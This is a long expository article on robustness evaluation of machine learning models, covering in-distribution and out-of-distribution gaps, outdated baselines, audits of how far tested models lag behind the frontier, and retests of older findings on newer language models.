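# How Evaluation Baselines Should Track Model Generations in Robustness Research

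## What a robustness result says and what its baseline is

Robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. Some shifts occur naturally, as when a spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort this year's. Researchers create others on purpose, for instance by blurring photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to deliberately altered images predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) still describes modern language models as brittle on data unlike their training data.

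A robustness measurement usually compares a model's scores on two test sets. Suppose a team trains a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews positive or negative, on reviews from one website. The classifier correctly labels 92% of unseen reviews from that site, the in-distribution (ID) test set, and 85% of reviews from a second site, the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. The robustness gap is the ID score minus the OOD score, here 7 points.

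A model with a smaller gap can still be the worse choice for shifted data. Taori and colleagues give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, although the second is more accurate on the shifted data. A gap may also arise because the second site's reviews are harder, for people as well as for models, rather than because of the shift. Taori and colleagues guarded against this by using natural test sets whose labels people had checked.

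With text, it is also hard to decide what counts as OOD. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the definition is less clear-cut for language than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because the natural distribution of language is hard to define.

### Three things called a baseline

Whether 7 points is a good result depends on what the team sets it against, and "baseline" can mean three different things here.

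The most familiar kind of baseline is the comparison model, whose scores appear beside the new method's in the results table. If a standard classifier loses 12 points where the new method loses 7, the method has saved 5 points relative to that classifier. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes what happens when the comparison gets old. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The best system they studied, ReasoNet, fell from 81 to 39 on F1, a score for overlap with the correct answer. BERT-Base, released a year later, fell only from 87 to 64 on the same items, and XLNet-Base, from 2019, fell from 89 to 69. Papers went on citing the 2017 failure as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

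"Baseline" can also mean a reference line, a curve fitted to the scores of many ordinary models that predicts a model's OOD score from its ID score. Taori and colleagues use the word this way, and call a model's OOD score minus the predicted score its effective robustness. A reference line becomes outdated when models start to learn from different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on captioned photographs from another collection. Which group looked more robust depended on which collection supplied the ID test set.

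A robustness result also depends on the benchmark, meaning the test sets and how they are scored. ImageNet-C is a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that today's web-gathered training sets already contain blurred and badly compressed images, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for models trained on them. Scores on such benchmarks are also saturating, so they no longer reliably separate the best models. Other benchmarks are built using a particular model. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while scores rise very quickly among stronger models.

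The comparison models, the benchmark and the reference line can each be wrong independently of the others. A team might add the newest model to its comparison but test it on ImageNet-C, a stale benchmark. Another might write new test items but run only BERT, an outdated model, on them. Either team could also use a reference line fitted to models trained on different data, and readers could not detect that mistake from the results table.

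### Four generations of language models

A model generation is a group of models from the same period that share a training recipe. There have been roughly four generations of language models, and each brought changes in the training data, how researchers pose tasks, or how they score answers.

Until about 2018, researchers mostly trained a network from scratch for each task, typically an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The word representations were often pretrained on a large body of text, but the network learned the task entirely from one labelled dataset. The input was a text such as a review, the output was one of a fixed set of labels, and the score was the share of correct labels. ID and OOD had a clear meaning in this setting.

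*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) moved most of the learning to an earlier stage by pretraining a network on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. The network learned to predict a selected 15% of the word pieces, most of which were hidden. Researchers then added an output layer and fine-tuned a separate copy of the whole network on labelled examples for each task. *RoBERTa* (2019) kept the approach and raised the amount of text from 16GB to over 160GB, including 63 million news articles and a large set of web pages. The form of the tasks and the scoring hardly changed. Since the labelled examples still came from one known source, researchers could reuse their old ID and OOD test sets unchanged.

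That stopped being straightforward with prompting. GPT-3, the subject of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was trained on hundreds of billions of word pieces, most of them from web pages. Its developers tested it without fine-tuning, by giving it a written description of the task, some solved examples, or both. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option. For free text, they used F1, exact match or BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference text. They tried to remove benchmark items from the training data, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. The presence of test items or close variants of them in the training data is called contamination.

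GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned it into an instruction-tuned model. Their 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used those predictions as a reward in further training. The main measure was human preference, and evaluators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

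With such a model, a sentiment test is a request in ordinary words and the model answers in prose, so somebody has to decide whether "mostly favourable" counts as positive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution under test, and counts new prompt styles, new tools and changes in automated judges as distribution shifts. The old ID label also becomes less reliable. BOSS, a 2023 suite that the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, designates Amazon reviews as the ID set for sentiment. That label is accurate for a classifier fine-tuned on those reviews, but it is a guess for a prompted model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

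Reasoning models, the newest of the four, write out long working before they answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last of these sets reasoning models apart. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, applying reinforcement learning, fine-tuning again on a mix of reasoning and other material, and finishing with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, reports that the reward in the reasoning stage came from automatic checks, such as matching the final answer or running the code. Much of the material such a model learns from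 is therefore its own successful attempts.

Evaluators usually grade a model's final answer and ignore its reasoning. But they can now often set how much the model reasons, or turn reasoning off, and the same model can score differently depending on the setting. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off.

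### An example from 2020

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the change from the from-scratch generation to the BERT generation while it was happening. (The Transformer is the network design used in BERT and nearly every language model since.) They built distribution shifts from seven existing datasets. Models trained on IMDb's long amateur film reviews had to classify the short expert reviews in SST-2, and vice versa. They split Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon reviews by product. Other datasets covered sentence similarity (one set of captions against another, and headlines against other news sentences) and reading comprehension (CNN against the Daily Mail). The last task was textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another (telephone transcripts against letters and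 face-to-face talk).

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* tests thirteen models: a bag-of-words model (which ignores word order), several networks built on ready-made word vectors, and pretrained Transformers. Its appendix gives the film-review accuracies in percent, with gaps computed before rounding.

| Model | Trained and tested on IMDb (ID) | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 (OOD) | Gap | Gap when trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb |
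|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| LSTM (word2vec) | 89.9 | 63.7 | 26.3 | 9.5 |
| ConvNet (word2vec) | 91.0 | 83.0 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| BERT Large | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The measured benefit of pretraining depends heavily on the baseline model. BERT Base's IMDb gap is 22 points smaller than the LSTM's, but less than 4 points smaller than that of the ConvNet, another older design with almost the same ID score as BERT Base. In the reverse direction, BERT Base does not reduce the gap relative to the ConvNet.

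The benefit of pretraining was clearer on other datasets. In a sentence similarity task, moving from one set of captions to another lowered the LSTM's correlation with human ratings from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa's stayed at 94. But moving from headlines to another source of news sentences lowered RoBERTa's correlation by nearly 16 points.

The reading-comprehension results show that a difference in test difficulty can look like the effect of a distribution shift. BERT Base scored lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN regardless of which it was trained on, so its "gap" was negative when it was trained on the Daily Mail. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably concluded that the two test sets differ in difficulty.

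They argued that higher accuracy could not be the whole explanation, because accuracy gains do not reliably shrink the gap. Diverse pretraining data seemed to be part of the explanation. The volume of data might also help, but it could not explain everything, since BERT had learned from roughly 3 billion word pieces and the GloVe word vectors from roughly 840 billion.

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (April 2020) concludes that pretrained Transformers generalise "far better than previous models" and are "moderately robust". The first claim is as sound now as it was then, because the previous models are fixed. The second has no fixed comparison and could reflect only what existed at the time, a month before GPT-3. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) makes the same comparison with "earlier architectures", then names shifts that language models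 still handle badly, including very long inputs and conversations of many turns. None of the seven datasets in the 2020 paper tests either of these shifts.

### Five kinds of robustness claim

Papers make at least five kinds of claim about robustness, often several in one abstract, and a new model generation does not affect them all in the same way.

1. The size of a gap, such as BERT Base's 4.3 points from IMDb to SST-2. This is the most perishable kind, since a newer model may have trained on plenty of text resembling both test sets.

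2. A ranking of methods, for example that RoBERTa holds up better than BERT Large. A ranking can survive while every score in it rises, but it collapses if the newer models already have whatever the better method used to add.

3. A mechanism, meaning an account of why models fail or hold up. It should carry over as long as the cause is still there, and new training data can remove the cause: Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, found that a model trained on a better entailment dataset no longer broke on HANS, a set of items written to catch models that judge entailment by shared words.

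4. The existence of a failure, like ReasoNet's collapse on the distracting sentences. It stays true of the named model for good, and whether a successor shares it is an open question until someone runs the test.

5. A trend with scale. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT had no smaller gaps than the small versions, but BERT Large has 340 million parameters and GPT-3 about 500 times as many, and because later generations changed their data and training along with their size, a newer and bigger model is not simply the next point on the same curve.

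## How far the models in published studies lag behind current ones

Researchers often publish results about models that newer ones have already replaced. In an early count, Bowman drew ten papers on pretrained models at random from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a conference on language processing. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. A similar count for EMNLP, a conference later that year, found a median lag of two years.

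Ten papers are too few to describe a field. Three larger audits appeared in 2026, two on language model evaluations in general and one on medical research. None was specifically about robustness studies.

### The gap in capability

Gringras and Salahshoor ran the largest of the three. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "GPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested a named language model on an applied task and gave a numerical result, which left 18,574. Most came from medicine or a mixed "other" group, and the rest from law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

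For each paper, they took the most capable model tested and compared it with the frontier model, meaning the most capable one publicly available on the date of the test. Both scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many benchmarks. Among the 12,668 papers with usable scores, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points. The middle half ran from 1.12 to 16.72, and in 17% of papers there was no gap at all. (The audit's abstract, dated April 2026, has a slightly larger median of 10.85.)

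An ECI score means little on its own, so Gringras and Salahshoor compare the median gap with the distance between named models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, and the median gap is about 1.3 times that 7.9-point difference. They also average four steps between major generations, such as Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, and get 12.29 points. The median paper was therefore almost a generation behind on the day of the test.

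The gap between the models in published studies and current ones grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models researchers tested improved at only about two-thirds of that rate. The gap grew unevenly, with a median of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. In about 8% of the papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was still GPT-3.5 or older, at least under the audit's rule for papers that mention only "ChatGPT".

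### How firm the 10.45 points are

Most of the test dates behind the headline figure are guesses. Gringras and Salahshoor could search the full text of 4,757 papers for test dates, and they found one in only 18.4% of them. For all the other papers, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They then tried other assumptions.

| How the gap is calculated | Median gap (ECI points) |
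|---|---|
| Main analysis: testing 180 days before publication unless the paper gives a date | 10.45 |
| Testing on the day of publication unless the paper gives a date | 14.84 |
| Testing 365 days before publication unless the paper gives a date | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" without a version: model assigned by test date | 9.01 |
| "ChatGPT" without a version: best OpenAI model then available in it | 2.21 |
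| Papers mentioning "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |

The 746 papers don't rely on the guess about dates, and their median gap is only a third of the headline figure. But they are not typical. Among papers with full text, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. Full texts were also easier to get for 2023 and 2024 than for 2026. Since the median gap for 2024 was so small, a sample weighted towards that year could show a small gap even if the 180-day guess were right.

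The row for testing on the day of publication comes closest to a reader's situation, because someone who opens a new paper compares its results with the models available that day, regardless of when the tests were run. By that comparison, the gap is closer to 15 points than 10.

How the audit counted "ChatGPT" matters as much as the dates. It was the main model in 1,897 papers, with no version given, and the audit counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text of 189 of these papers named a specific OpenAI model, which was closer to the frontier than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 cases, level with it in 70, and never further away. The rule therefore overstates the gap for some papers. Correcting those 189 left the median at 10.45, but they are only a tenth of the 1,897.

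It was also hard to decide which model was a paper's main one. Two people coded a sample by hand, and their agreement on this point (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect) was below the 0.80 that the study plan required. The plan called for a halt in that case, but the researchers missed this because the check they ran measured something else. The problem seems to have had little effect on the result. The median was 10.45 using the least outdated model listed in each paper and 14.01 using the most outdated.

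The direction of the result is solid, because the median gap and its yearly growth stayed positive under every publication delay tested and on two other capability scales. The size of the result is much less certain, and anyone who cites 10.45 points should also cite 3.52.

### Age, price tier and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a paper can fall behind the frontier, which are temporal lag, tier lag and missing configuration details. Temporal lag means that the model was once current, but better ones have come out since.

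Tier lag comes from testing a cheaper version when a stronger one is available. Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day, so a team that tested only Sonnet was behind from the start. The audit found 4,014 papers where a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. Their median tier lag was 12.63 points.

The median tier lag deserves little weight. The calculation includes only papers with a stronger sibling model, so the lag is always above zero. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier lag is zero.

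Most papers omit some configuration details, such as whether the model could search the web or reason at length before answering. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed in the full text whether the model had access to them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model or to how the researchers ran it.

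Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether negative findings come disproportionately from outdated models, as many critics suspect, and found no evidence that they do. Papers with negative conclusions had a gap 0.29 points smaller than papers with positive ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Among journal articles, negative papers had a slightly larger gap than positive ones, and among preprints they had a smaller one. These differences may be due to chance, because they fitted the statistical model fourteen times without correcting for the number of attempts.

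This null result weakens the idea that researchers get failures by picking weak models, but it does not settle Bowman's worry about what happens after publication. He argues that researchers tend to deliberately repeat successes, but not failures, on the next generation of models. If so, an outdated failure will stay in circulation longer than an outdated success, even when the models in both papers were equally outdated at publication.

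### Age in days

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, used a simpler measure, the number of days between the release of the newest model tested and the day the paper appeared. He selected 40 empirical studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, to cover a wide range of tasks and publication types.

The median model age was 281 days, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 75 to 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. The remaining study was a laboratory report. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one model family tested already had a public successor. Only three studies clearly included a rerun of some or all of the evaluation on a successor model. Another added a newer model late without presenting it as an update.

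Iacono picked the sample by hand, using AI-assisted searching and no fixed search terms, and coded it alone. All 40 studies included an OpenAI model, which may reflect how he searched. As he says, three refreshes in 40 studies therefore can't be treated as a rate for any field. The ages may also understate how old the models behind each study's main evidence were, because he counted the newest model even where most of the analysis used older ones.

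Although the sample was hand-picked, it shows that a recent paper may not include a recent model. In three of the preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. The contrast between journals and preprints also fits the much larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, where the median gap was 12.63 ECI points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) argue that the choice of model does more than slow peer review to explain why some kinds of study lag further behind. They mapped 11,628 records in PubMed, the index of medical research, from January 2023 to June 2026. Over that period, the average time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication rose from about four months to about eighteen. Randomised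 trials used models more than a year older than those in ordinary empirical studies. But among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. The difference arose because 62% of trials used a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

Their argument is weaker than it looks. A slow trial is more likely to see its model discontinued before publication, so a discontinued model can reflect delay as well as the researchers' choice. If a study names a model family that is still available, the method also seems to count it as using that family's latest release, which would hide differences within the group. The group contains only 22 trials, a limit that Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge.

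### What is known about robustness papers

Nobody appears to have published an audit of which models robustness researchers choose, and the audits above are a poor substitute. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for terms such as "LLM" and "GPT", so they could easily have missed studies of BERT or image classifiers. Among the medical records with a measurable lag, only 3.4% involved BERT or other models of its era.

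The closest thing to an audit within the field covers datasets. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 53 studies of adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input meant to cause an error, on models that work with tables of data. The studies used 61 datasets, of which 12 dated from before 2010 and one from 1936. More than half of the datasets appeared in only one study, which makes it hard to compare attacks. Gupta and colleagues similarly reviewed 177 language-processing papers, but they recorded the training and test sets, not the models.

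Individual papers show that researchers still use old models, but not how common this is. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (November 2026) tests image classifiers such as VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception, all designs from the mid-2010s. It adds attacks, which an earlier comparison of the same models had left out. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much ordinary accuracy image models lose when developers train them to resist attacks. It takes its models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the 98 models in its largest group came out between 2018 and 2024.

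*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) sets up a benchmark for defences against attacks on text models. Its main models are the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which it describes as the most common baselines in earlier work on defences. If that is right, the lag in this part of robustness research is probably longer than in the audited fields, where GPT-4o was the most common main model by late 2025. This is an inference from a few papers, though, and a proper count would be easy to do.

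### The case for older baselines

An old model has advantages as a baseline. Its weights are fixed and anyone can download them, so a team in 2026 can run the same BERT that another team ran in 2019. A company can change or withdraw a model it offers through a commercial interface at any time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials in their records specified the model version. Nobody can repeat a trial of a commercial model if the report gives neither the version nor the access date.

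Researchers may also know what data an old model was trained on, as they do for BERT, and can then check that an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is in fact OOD, whereas for most commercial models they can only guess.

Cost is another reason for the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a frontier reasoning model at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same company. Robustness studies multiply this expense because they run each model on many versions of the same test. Hardware also limits fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 that a model with 13 billion parameters had to be split across several of the largest GPUs when the training set was big.

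Using older models also keeps results comparable. Bowman sharply criticizes outdated baselines, but he accepts that researchers have reason to keep using a model if they know they can reproduce an earlier effect on it. A new attack tested only on a new model could look weaker than an old attack merely because the model is better.

Finally, people still use older models. Gupta and colleagues argue that many applications do not need a general-purpose system, and that a fine-tuned model of moderate size still does better on a single task. For a company that runs a RoBERTa spam filter, a study of RoBERTa is more relevant than a study of a frontier model.

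*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* leaves out generative models such as Llama and ChatGPT, on the grounds that they do worse than fine-tuned encoders on unaltered classification tasks. Excluding inaccurate models is sound, because their robustness means little. But the claim about accuracy dates from January 2025 and concerns models that have since been replaced, so it needs retesting as much as any claim about BERT does.

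### The case against them

The main objection is that readers mistake a result about a weak model for one about models in general. Gupta and colleagues complain, as the 2022 version of Bowman's paper did, that researchers still use BERT-base, a 2018 model, although a single GPU is enough to fine-tune larger and better-pretrained models.

Bowman calls the BERT-only studies a missed opportunity. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have nearly the same design and software interface as BERT, so most analyses would run on them unchanged, and the results could be very different. On SuperGLUE's Winograd task, a small test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. A paper that tested only BERT would have reported a basic inability that DeBERTa, which was already available, did not have.

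The error grows in literature reviews. Papers announcing new models report successes, while papers analysing failures come out years later and concern older models. A reviewer who combines the two will compare the strengths of current models with the weaknesses of earlier ones, and may doubt successes that are real. Bowman adds that people who run an AI system can see how well it works, and are less likely to listen to warnings about real harms if researchers tell them it fails at things it plainly does.

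The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most arguments for old models are arguments for open, documented and affordable ones. The newer DeBERTa was as easy to download as BERT and almost as cheap to run. Only comparability and continued use specifically favour the oldest model. They are reasons for keeping BERT in a study, but not for testing it alone unless the study's conclusion is about BERT.

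This lag does not show that results from older models are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun the experiments in any of the 18,574 papers, and they leave open whether any single conclusion would change on a newer model. Iacono notes that a later model may perform much the same, and that an old study may remain the best evidence about the system it tested.

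Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study that found AI often gave people wrong health advice. The volunteers had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time of the article ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2. The errors came mostly from the way people asked their questions, so a newer model might fail in the same way, or it might ask for the missing details. Finding out would take a new trial with new volunteers.

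## Which older findings held when larger and instruction-tuned models were tested

Several teams have rerun older robustness tests on newer language models. Of the five kinds of claim, those about the size of a gap have held up worst, because many gaps between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores have shrunk or closed. Many specific failures persist, some in a milder form, and one well-tested mechanism found in models of BERT's generation also appears in models from 2026. Rankings have reversed in some comparisons, often when researchers ran the models differently. Increasing model size has helped, but only up to a point.

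In most of these retests, researchers only prompted the newer models, whereas the older ones had been fine-tuned on each task, so a different result could come from the change of model or the change of method. Gupta and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fine-tuning 19 models of different sizes and designs in the same way.

### Gaps that have closed

Gupta and colleagues collected pairs of training and test sets, called splits, from 177 language-processing papers published from 2020 to 2022. They kept the 13 training datasets that at least four papers had used with an OOD test or a challenge set (test items written to expose a suspected weakness), which left 101 splits. They fine-tuned models ranging from T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, to OPT-13B, with about 13 billion.

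Under their rule, a split no longer shows an OOD problem if at least one fine-tuned model scores over 90% on the ID test set and at most 3 points lower on the OOD test set, a margin that allows for random variation. Fourteen splits met the rule, and a small model was enough for most of them.

In 2020, BERT Base lost 4.3 points in the shift from IMDb to SST-2. In the retest, DeBERTa-v3-Base, a later model with 184 million parameters, lost 0.3 points, scoring 91.4% on IMDb and 91.1% on SST-2.

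The rule is easy to apply but lenient. A split passes if just one of the 19 models succeeds on it, even if most fail. A loss of 3 points can also be large for an accurate model, since one that falls from 95% to 92% makes 60% more errors. The rule also doesn't specify how to interpret a small gap between two low scores. Gupta and colleagues found such gaps when they prompted Mistral-7B with a few solved examples, and they warn that a gap may appear on these splits once ID accuracy improves.

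A model that closes the gap on one split can still do poorly on other datasets. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that IMDb and SST, the dataset behind SST-2, are one of the most similar pairs of sentiment datasets. When they trained T5-large on Amazon reviews, it scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb, which is easier because it has no neutral reviews. But it scored only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool sentiment models.

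Textual entailment shows the same contrast. After training on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, T5-11B lost only 1.3 points on SNLI, a similar one. Every model lost at least 14.8 points on DNLI, which draws its sentences from dialogues. GLUE-X, a 2023 robustness suite, includes SNLI but not DNLI, so it tests the shift that models already handle. Gupta and colleagues also found that nearly all the splits for verifying claims and recognising paraphrases still caused failures. In reading comprehension, no model combined an in-distribution score above 90 with a similar out-of-distribution score.

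Prompted models have since done well on some tests that fine-tuned models failed. A model that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI scored 37.1% on ContractNLI, where the task is to judge statements about a contract. *LOGicalThought* (2025) lists earlier studies in which GPT-4 scored between 82% and 96%, depending on the type of contract. Those studies also posed the task differently and may have used different test items, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

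### Failures that remained

For the challenge sets, Gupta and colleagues considered only models that scored at least 85 on the ID test, since somebody might deploy those. The table gives the best score among these models.

| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Best score | Points below the same model's ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | Entailment items that people wrote to fool strong models | 66.0 | 26.1 |
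| ANLI, round 2 | The same, against stronger models | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | The same, against stronger models again | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| HANS, word overlap | The second sentence reuses words from the first | 98.9 | None (6.8 above) |
| HANS, subsequence | The second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | The second sentence is a complete phrase from the first | 71.2 | 21.1 |
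| PAWS-QQP | Questions with nearly the same words can differ in meaning | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| AddSent | The passage contains a distracting sentence | 84.1 | 9.7 |

Models have trouble with HANS sentences such as "The judge near the lawyer slept", which contains the words "the lawyer slept" but doesn't mean that the lawyer slept. Models that had learned to handle reused words in general still got this kind of sentence wrong. Gupta and colleagues also list a best score of 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake if no model exceeded 71.2% on two of its three equal parts. The table leaves out T5-11B trained on WANLI, the better dataset that fixed the problem with HANS, because its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%.

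The distracting sentences that misled ReasoNet in 2017 still caused errors in newer models, but fewer. BERT-Base scored 64 on them, and the best model in the retest scored 84.1. Sentiment classifiers no longer had much trouble with their challenge sets.

ANLI has also become easier for newer models. The best scores in the table average 56.4% over the three rounds. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight prompted language models in November 2026. Qwen3.8-27B reached 75.2% and Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, reached 77.9%. Grok 4.7 did better on ANLI than on MNLI, where it scored 71.8%, although it was tested on only the first 400 items of each task. Because a prompted model may never have trained on MNLI's labels, the difference between its MNLI and ANLI scores can't be read as a robustness gap, as it was for the fine-tuned models.

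Basic skills were another weak point. CheckList, a method from 2020, tests models on simple items involving skills such as handling synonyms, negation, typos and the order of events. Gupta and colleagues applied 53 such tests to models that judge whether two questions are duplicates. All the models scored over 89% on the standard test, but one had a CheckList score of 51%. Each model exceeded 95% on fewer than 45% of the CheckList tests. On seven tests, covering five skills, no model exceeded 60%.

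A contrast set is a group of nearly identical items, some with different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. Gupta and colleagues gave Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned model, an instruction and eight solved examples. On four datasets, it answered many more groups correctly than the 2020 models had, but its scores stayed low on every dataset except IMDb. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it improved on the ordinary items without a matching improvement on the groups. Asking it to reason step by step did not help on any dataset.

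Some shortfall on contrast sets is inevitable, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four items in a group right only 66% of the time. The models from 2020 had also been fine-tuned for each task, so the comparison with them involves a change in how models were used as well as a change of model. Flan-T5 had an advantage because its instruction tuning included training data for all but one of the datasets.

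Adversarial attacks on text classifiers turned out to succeed less often than reported, even without testing a newer model. Studies usually counted an attack as successful whenever an edit changed a correct prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that many of these edits changed the text's meaning enough to make the original label wrong, and that a simple detector caught many of the others. Success rates fell sharply when they counted only edits that preserved the correct label and escaped the detector. The exact rates are uncertain because they used GPT-4 to judge whether the correct label had changed, and its judgments were wrong an estimated 10–20% of the time.

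### Negation from BERT to GPT-5

Negation has caused problems for every generation of models tested so far. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small change to items from existing datasets, such as typos, passive sentences, slang and added negation. People checked the changes and corrected the labels where necessary. The team fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5 for four classification tasks. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on the same four tasks and two more, using prompts without solved examples.

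Their instability score is roughly the percentage of items on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after the change. A lower score is better. These are the scores for negation:

| Task | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 25.5 | 21.4 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| Spotting contradictions in a dialogue | 29.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
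| Sentiment | 22.9 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Finding names in a text | 4.8 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | not tested | 15.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | not tested | 24.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |

Adding a "not" often changes the right answer. In one of the mathematics problems, a third of the girls in a class were on a sports team, and in the altered version a third of them were not. A model that overlooks the change solves the original problem instead.

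With about 100 items per test, small differences between models mean little. BERT's score of 25.5 on pronouns has a 95% confidence interval from 17.9 to 35.0, which contains the scores of all the newer models. The data therefore show no sign of real progress on pronouns. The reasoning models did about twice as well as the others in mathematics, but even there the intervals overlap. Otmakhova and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 what kind of change they had made to each item, but this did not consistently improve its performance.

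### An explanation that carried over

A failure that persists may no longer have the same cause. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined this possibility for a result from 2021 and 2022. Fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa kept much of their accuracy on MNLI after researchers removed every noun or shuffled the words, although people found many of the resulting items hard or impossible to answer.

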